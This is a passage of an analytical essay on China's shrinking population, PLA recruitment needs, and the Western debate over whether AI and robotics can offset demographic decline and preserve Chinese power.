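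The casualty argument also comes mainly from abroad. If most soldiers are only children, each death may end a family line and leave two parents without support in old age. Ryan, a retired Australian general, calls this a problem without precedent in modern warfare. In *China’s Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), Nicholas Eberstadt, who studies demography at the American Enterprise Institute, asks how many casualties an only-child army could tolerate.

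The argument is plausible and, if correct, would mean that Beijing has a strong motive to send machines first. It is untested, because China last fought a major war in 1979, a year before the one-child policy began. The Chinese authors who welcome lower casualties also have an ordinary reason to, since every army would rather lose equipment than people.

### How many recruits China needs

The PLA has about two million active personnel. It reached that size after a deliberate cut of 300,000, which the government reported in the 2019 white paper. The decision to cut suggests that the PLA is not running out of people.

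Conscripts serve for two years, and those who stay on as sergeants can serve for up to 28 (Allen 2022, *The Evolution of the PLA's Enlisted Force*). If the average soldier stays for five years, a force of two million needs 400,000 new people a year, which is about what outside specialists usually estimate. The table compares that intake with the number of young men who turn 18, assuming that 53 percent of babies are boys and ignoring deaths in childhood.

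| Turn 18 in | Born in | Births | Young men | Share needed for 400,000 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2008 | 16.1 million | 8.5 million | 4.7% |
| 2034 | 2016 | 18.3 million | 9.7 million | 4.1% |
| 2037 | 2019 | 14.7 million | 7.8 million | 5.1% |
| 2041 | 2023 | 8.9 million | 4.7 million | 8.5% |
| 2043 | 2025 | 7.92 million | 4.2 million | 9.5% |

The size of the recruiting pool should therefore not make recruiting harder until the mid-2030s. After that, the pool shrinks fast. Eberstadt expects the group aged 18 to 23 to be less than half its present size by 2050, and thinks China may have fewer young men of military age in 2049 than it had at the revolution in 1949.

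Even then, the PLA would need fewer than one in ten young men, and women also serve. But many young men are unfit or unwilling. If half of those turning 18 in 2043 were unsuitable, the PLA would need almost one in five of the rest, and employers would be competing for them too. To take the same share as today, it would have to cut its intake to about 200,000. Unmanned forces could make such a cut possible, but only if they need fewer people in total.

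American researchers reach similar conclusions about the near term. In a September 2025 newsletter, the research institute RAND saw minimal immediate concern for the size of China's military but more significant challenges in later decades. Montoya and colleagues cite another RAND study, by Mark Cozad and Jennie Wenger, to argue that the PLA's modest needs and the large number of jobless young people protect it for now. These potential recruits include the graduates who worry Cai Fang.

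### Better recruits, and keeping them

For now, quality and retention limit the PLA more than numbers do. RAND's researchers concluded that a more advanced Chinese military will need fewer but better recruits, according to Small Wars Journal. Chinese recruitment policy has also shifted toward quality. Hsieh Yu-lin (2023), a retired Taiwanese colonel, describes how volunteers replaced conscripts as the core of the system and the PLA began taking in recruits twice a year instead of once. The law now favors professionals over conscripts, and recruiters give priority to people with science and engineering training, according to RSIS (2021), a school of international studies in Singapore.

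The conscription regulations that took effect in May 2023 also favor university students. Hung Tzu-chieh of Taiwan's defense research institute reports that some scholars read them as preparation for both low birth rates and high-tech war. That reading again comes from outside observers, and preparation for high-tech war would be enough to explain the rules.

These young people have the best alternatives. 9DASHLINE's *Ageing China increases its military spending* explains that many only children expect to support two parents and look for better-paid civilian work, and that the villages that used to supply most soldiers are aging faster than the cities. According to Ryan, the PLA has loosened fitness and eyesight requirements, recruited more women, widened access to psychological support and reduced restrictions on smartphones during exercises. It has also raised the maximum enlistment age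 from 24 to 26, according to Business Insider, which describes the PLA as short of recruits. The higher limit also admits older graduates, so the PLA may have raised it partly to recruit people with more skills.

Doubts about the toughness of these recruits are harder to assess. Sun Youpeng, an only child who joined after university in 2010, told the South China Morning Post in *Soldiers of the one-child era* that he cried under his blanket every night in his first year. Ryan cites a 2011 study that found that only children born under the policy were less trusting and less willing to take risks than people with siblings. Recruits in other countries get homesick too, and neither source shows how a trained unit would behave in combat.

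The shortage of technicians is a more concrete problem, and unmanned forces could make it worse. In the Lokmat Times story, an analyst named Nishimura says China has deployed many more warships and fighters but does not operate them at high rates, apparently because it cannot train enough soldiers to maintain and repair them. Drones and robots also need maintenance, so replacing riflemen with machines saves the PLA recruits it can still find easily but requires technicians, whom it struggles to attract and keep.

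## The Western dispute over whether AI offsets China's demographic decline

Western analysts mostly agree on the population forecasts. They disagree about how much a smaller, older population would weaken China as a great power, and how far AI and robots could compensate. The best-known authors on both sides give AI only a few sentences, so their claims about it rest on much less work than their claims about population.

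### Beckley's measure of power

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that analysts overrate China because they count its resources without subtracting its costs. He draws up a balance sheet of assets and liabilities for each country, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his 2018 book. Beckley (2025), in *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, describes net resources as what a state has left after providing for its people, sustaining its economy and securing its territory. He reports that states with more net resources won 80 percent of wars over the past two centuries.

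A full balance sheet is hard to draw up, so in his 2018 article "The Power of Nations" Beckley used a shortcut:

power index = GDP × GDP per head = GDP² ÷ population

GDP measures the size of the economy, and GDP per head is a proxy for how efficiently a country turns its resources into military strength. Nineteenth-century China had a huge economy but scores badly because nearly all its output went to keeping its people alive.

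Oddly, a country's index can rise under this formula because its population shrinks. If China's population falls by 10 percent and robots keep output constant, the index rises by about 11 percent (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). The table shows this case and three others, with output, population and the index all starting at 100.

| What happens to output | Output | Population | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots keep it constant | 100 | 90 | 111 |
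| It falls just enough to leave the index unchanged | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| It falls as much as the population | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| It falls by 24.5 percent | 75.5 | 90 | 63 |

The last row is there because Beckley expects China to lose about 240 million working-age adults over 25 years, or 24.5 percent, which fits the wider definition of working age, 15 to 64. The total population would shrink much less, by just over 150 million people (about 11 percent) by 2050, according to a United Nations projection that the demographer Nicholas Eberstadt cites in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. So on Beckley's index, China would lose a great deal of power if output fell in line with the number of workers, and would gain some if machines fully replaced the lost workers.

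The cost of supporting the old may reverse this result. The index counts every person as the same burden, but Beckley expects China to add 178 million retirees. If the total population still falls by 150 million, China must have about 330 million fewer younger people. The total cost of support would then rise if an old person cost more than about 1.8 times as much to support as a younger one. That is possible, given the cost of nursing and medicine at the end of life, and Eberstadt expects one in ten Chinese to be over 80 by 2050. China could then have fewer resources left for power even though its index had risen.

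The state's budget could suffer sooner, because parents pay much of the cost of raising children, while pensions and health care fall more heavily on the government. Bloomberg's *China bets on productivity over population to drive its economy* (2021) reports a calculation by Wang Feng, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine. He found that if China raised pensions, health care and education to the level that developed countries had a decade earlier, spending would reach 20 percent of GDP by 2030, while taxes would bring in only 17 percent.

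### Beckley on AI

Beckley's later work is about decline. *The Peril of Peaking Powers* argues that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years have been those whose growth slowed after a long boom. By 2025 Beckley was writing that China was already peaking, noting that its GDP had fallen from 70 to 64 percent of America's between 2020 and 2024 and that only a third of its working-age adults had finished high school.

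Beckley separately argues against expecting AI to offset demographic decline. He writes that most economists expect AI to add only about one percentage point to annual growth. AI is good at digital tasks, he argues, but the worst labor shortages are in physical and social work. Hospitals, for example, need nurses more than faster scans. Robots remain clumsy outside controlled settings, and people have to check the output of systems that make random errors. He adds that the large gains may take decades because economies have to reorganize around new tools.

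But the gain of one percentage point a year that Beckley finds disappointing would make up for almost 90 percent of the output lost to China's shrinking workforce, since a decline of 24.5 percent in 25 years is 1.1 percent a year. He writes that major economies would need productivity gains of two to five percent a year to make up for their demographic losses, which is much more than this arithmetic implies for China. Presumably his figure is what it would take to keep growth at its old pace, rather than to keep output level.

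Some of his evidence is also out of date. He cites a McKinsey survey in which roughly 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no material effect on profits. AI models have since become far better at programming, research and other skilled computer work, so a survey from 2025 or earlier is weak evidence of what firms can gain now. His point about physical work has held up better, since humanoid robots can still do only narrow factory jobs.

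In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley did not bring up AI. He said nobody does mass manufacturing better than the Chinese, but doubted that China can turn its scale into usable power, given its debts and its dependence on imported oil and foreign customers. He still called China a massive threat because he thinks slowing powers tend to spend more on their militaries.

In Acento's *Inteligencia artificial no puede frenar declive de China* (2026), Financial Times columnist Ruchir Sharma similarly argues that, even on official figures, the boost from AI is too small to outweigh a shrinking workforce, rising debt and a collapsed property market. His claim is about all three problems together, and AI could offset the shrinking workforce but not the other two.

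### Eberstadt on skills and families

Eberstadt is less hostile to the idea that technology can help. In his 2024 Foreign Affairs essay "The Age of Depopulation", he wrote that living standards can keep rising in an aging and shrinking world. In 2025, he told the Hoover Institution that he was cautiously optimistic about maintaining prosperity because humans are the most adaptable species.

He is much more pessimistic about China's power. East Asian birth rates are about half of what a stable population needs, so each generation will be roughly half the size of the one before. In the same essay, he argued that this will inevitably shrink China's workforce sharply and speed up its aging. By 2050, China's median age will be 52, higher than any country's has ever been.

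Eberstadt gives China some credit for its skilled workforce, which could reduce the effects of demographic decline. In another Foreign Affairs article, he warned that the United States is only about level with China in the total number of highly trained workers. Writing in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune in March 2026, he listed education, AI and robotics, and other research as potentially valuable ways for Beijing to compensate. But he objected that competitors can use them too, including the United States, which has milder demographic problems.

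Eberstadt seems to think technology helps least with family structure. When only children have only children, the next generation has no siblings, cousins, aunts or uncles. He calls the extended family the only reliable safety net Chinese people have ever had. When his Hoover interviewer mentioned that robots and computers could keep people company, Eberstadt made a brief remark about a "post human world" and returned to the subject of family. He expects something to fill the gap but admits he cannot picture what.

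This is probably his most original point and the hardest to test. A machine might take over some hours of nursing, but it is less clear what would replace a cousin who finds someone a job or an uncle who lends money for a shop, and GDP does not include that kind of help.

### The case for China's scale

In *Underestimating China* (2025), Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under President Biden, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, answer Beckley by name. They argue that a country can become more formidable strategically even as its economy slows. They emphasize scale, meaning the ability to turn size into efficiency. China makes about 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods and the United States about 15 percent, and they cite a United Nations estimate that these shares will be 45 and 11 percent in 2030.

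They call China's demographic problems serious in the long term but "manageable" in the medium term, which they consider more relevant to competition with the United States. The number of children under 15 grew by more than 30 million between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, as the grandchildren of the Mao-era baby boom were born. They also say the ratio of children and retirees to workers will stay below Japan's current level until 2050. They discuss AI in one sentence, predicting that investment in education, industrial robots and embodied AI will help China cope with labor problems. Doshi added in ChinaTalk's *Allied Scale* that some of the carmaker BYD's plants already run with few people on the assembly line.

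The echo of the baby boom is real but short, because the collapse in births reaches the labor market in the mid-2030s. Japan's experience also offers little reassurance about China. By Beckley's figures, Japan has about four times as many nurses per head, so the same ratio of dependents could do more damage in China.

Campbell and Doshi have a better argument about how to measure GDP. China's economy is smaller than America's at market exchange rates, but they estimate that it is 25 percent larger when adjusted for local prices. They prefer the adjusted figure because China pays for soldiers, weapons and infrastructure in local prices. With 1.4 billion Chinese and about 340 million Americans, Beckley's index gives China about 10 percent of American power if its GDP is 64 percent of America's, the figure Beckley uses, and 38 percent if it is 125 percent, as Campbell and Doshi estimate. That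 difference is far larger than the 11 percent gain from having fewer people. The adjustment probably overstates what China can buy abroad, including oil and advanced chips.

### Productivity instead of headcount

Other researchers object to judging the decline by headcount. In *China’s demographic dividend has moved from age-based labor supply to skill-based productivity*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used data on China's population and occupations and found that skills have overtaken age structure as the main driver of the country's development. In *Turning Demographic Pressure into Policy Innovation*, published by the Financial Times's Chinese site, the demographer Stuart Gietel-Basten proposes counting the people who actually work, weighting them by education, skills and health, and no longer treating every older person as fully dependent.

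The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's Demographics and Growth Potential in an Age of Machine Knowledge Capital* goes further, concluding that China "picked a good time to grow old". It argues that knowledge held in machines will drive the coming economy, so the supply of workers will matter less. It also notes that labor force participation fell from 79 percent in 1990 to 67 percent in 2020, mainly because more young people stayed in school. Part of the lost labor was therefore an investment in skills.

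These authors and Beckley disagree about the same workforce because he stresses how many adults lack a high school education, while they stress how fast young people's education is improving. Both are right, but about different age groups. As the least-educated workers retire, the average worker becomes more skilled, although China still has to employ or support the middle-aged people who left school early.

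*The Robotic Dividend*, a commentary from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, credits robots with China's continuing success in labor-intensive exports such as toys and textiles. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because most of China's new robots go to other industries and garment makers are still only testing them.

### Wang Feng's middle position

Wang Feng fits neither camp. In *Should or should not China be afraid of population decline?* (2023), he rejected the view that a falling population will end China's growth or global influence, and pointed to the country's huge gains in education and health. According to UC Irvine's *China's collapsing population* (2026), he told the BBC in 2026 that China's leaders and people have basically accepted that the population will shrink, and spoke of AI and robotics as the means to sustain growth.

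He does not extend this to care. The one-child policy created an estimated 200 million only-child families. In the Wilson Quarterly's *China Reaches Demographic Point of No Return*, he wrote that the parents in these families will soon need support that "cannot be accomplished by robots". Better care robots may prove him partly wrong, but his distinction between growth and care is more useful than a single verdict on whether technology offsets aging.

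### Does China gain more from AI than its rivals?

Beckley's population projections help quantify Eberstadt's objection that everyone can buy robots. Beckley expects China's working-age population to fall by 24.5 percent over 25 years, while America's grows by 3.7 percent. If employment follows these trends and AI raises output per worker by the same percentage in both countries, China's GDP would fall by about 27 percent relative to America's, however large the gain from AI. To avoid that relative decline, China would need its output per worker to grow about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than America's.

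A country that is still catching up can manage that for a while, as China's recent productivity growth shows. Beckley would reply that China's growth comes from heavy investment, and that the country has not become more efficient at using capital and labor together over the past decade.

There are reasons to expect either country to gain more from AI than the other. The United States leads in the most advanced models and, by Beckley's account, had about five times China's AI computing power after restricting chip exports in 2022. It also has a large service economy in which software can do much of the work. But a New York Times column, reprinted as The Nightly's *US-China power struggle*, places China just behind Silicon Valley in models and doubts that the American lead amounts to a clear advantage in hard power.

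China has the advantage in robots. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reports that Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for $16,000, about a tenth of the price of comparable Western machines, and that more than half of the leading humanoid companies are Chinese. Low prices matter most where wages are low, because employers there have less to gain from replacing workers with expensive machines. But Greeven (2026), in *‘China shock 3.0’ is coming. And it’ll be AI-powered robots*, expects China to export these robots in large numbers. If it does, its manufacturers will profit, but other aging countries will get the same relief from labor shortages.

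Gordon Chang, a longtime critic of Beijing, thinks automation will hurt China's position. In *China's robot revolution foreshadows its looming population collapse* (The Hill, 2025), he argues that robots even out labor costs around the world, so factories will move closer to their customers. He underrates everything else a factory needs. Doshi answers the general claim that industry will leave China with "poured concrete is poured concrete", and suppliers and engineers are almost as hard to move.

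The comparison also depends on the rival. By Beckley's figures, Japan will lose 25.5 percent of its workforce and Italy 27.5 percent, so equal gains from AI would leave China's position against them roughly unchanged. South Korea's central bank estimated that demographic pressure could cut the country's GDP by 16.5 percent between 2023 and 2050, and that AI and robots could limit the loss to 5.9 percent in favorable conditions, according to Digital Watch's *AI and robotics could offset impact of aging populations in Asia*. Campbell and Doshi want the United States to pool its strength with allies, including these three, so their coalition needs AI and robots as much as China does.

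America's demographic advantage depends on immigration. Eberstadt told the Hoover Institution that the United States will have more deaths than births within a decade. Michael Pollard, a sociologist at RAND, expects it to eventually go through what China is going through now, Small Wars Journal reports. If immigration stays low, the American workforce may not grow, and China would need a smaller lead in productivity to keep up.

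### Which work AI replaces

Most of these arguments depend on skilled people remaining scarce and valuable. If AI takes over much of the skilled work done on computers, China's shortage of well-educated adults will matter less, which weakens Beckley's case. But the schooling on which Wang Feng and Gu and colleagues base their arguments will also be worth less, and China already has more graduates than suitable jobs.

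So far AI has advanced fastest in office and research work, which does little for understaffed factories and care homes unless smarter models soon make robots more adaptable. None of these authors analyzes what would happen to China's power if AI could do nearly everything people do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that comparatively little rigorous research has examined how such systems would affect US-Chinese competition.

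### Who buys the output

Skeptics can grant that robots will replace every missing worker and still doubt that China will find enough buyers for what the robots make. Beckley puts consumption at 39 percent of China's GDP and notes that prices had fallen for nine straight quarters. Domestic demand is already weak, and more robots would mean more goods to sell. Huang (2026) warns in *The China Shock in the AI Era* that AI, combined with China's dominance in manufacturing, could create massive new economic imbalances. China can export the surplus only if other countries let it in. Rhodium Group argues in *China’s Moment of Weakness* that slower export growth now harms China much more than it did four years ago, through deflation, corporate debt and pressure on the currency.

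Campbell and Doshi reply that some of this weakness has a strategic use. Beijing has moved credit from housing into industry, and Chinese firms accept losses to win market share and drive competitors out of business. This may help them compete with foreign car makers, but it doesn't support pensioners. The Asia Society's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* finds that Beijing's efforts to automate, expand welfare and raise births often conflict, because funds are limited and automation may raise unemployment.

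In a news report posted by the University of Hong Kong, Tianzeng Xu of the Economist Intelligence Unit describes a "race between technology advancement and population aging." Xu thinks productivity could still support the pension system if technology outpaces aging by enough. The government would have to tax the gains, however, and according to Beckley's figures, tax receipts fell from 18.5 percent of GDP in 2014 to under 14 percent in 2022.

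### How soon it matters

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Doshi told ChinaTalk in 2025 that aging will do no strategic harm for another 20 years or so, while Beckley and Eberstadt mostly give projected totals for 2050, so the claims are compatible. Eberstadt notes that the population aged 15 to 64 has shrunk by only about 1 percent since its peak more than a decade ago, and most of the decline is still ahead.

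China's workforce will take decades to shrink, which weakens Beckley's point that AI may need decades to pay off. If AI spreads through the economy over 20 years, it will be in wide use at about the time China needs it most. Pensions are a more urgent problem. Beckley expects the funds to run out by 2035, so China may run short of money for its retirees well before it has a labor shortage.
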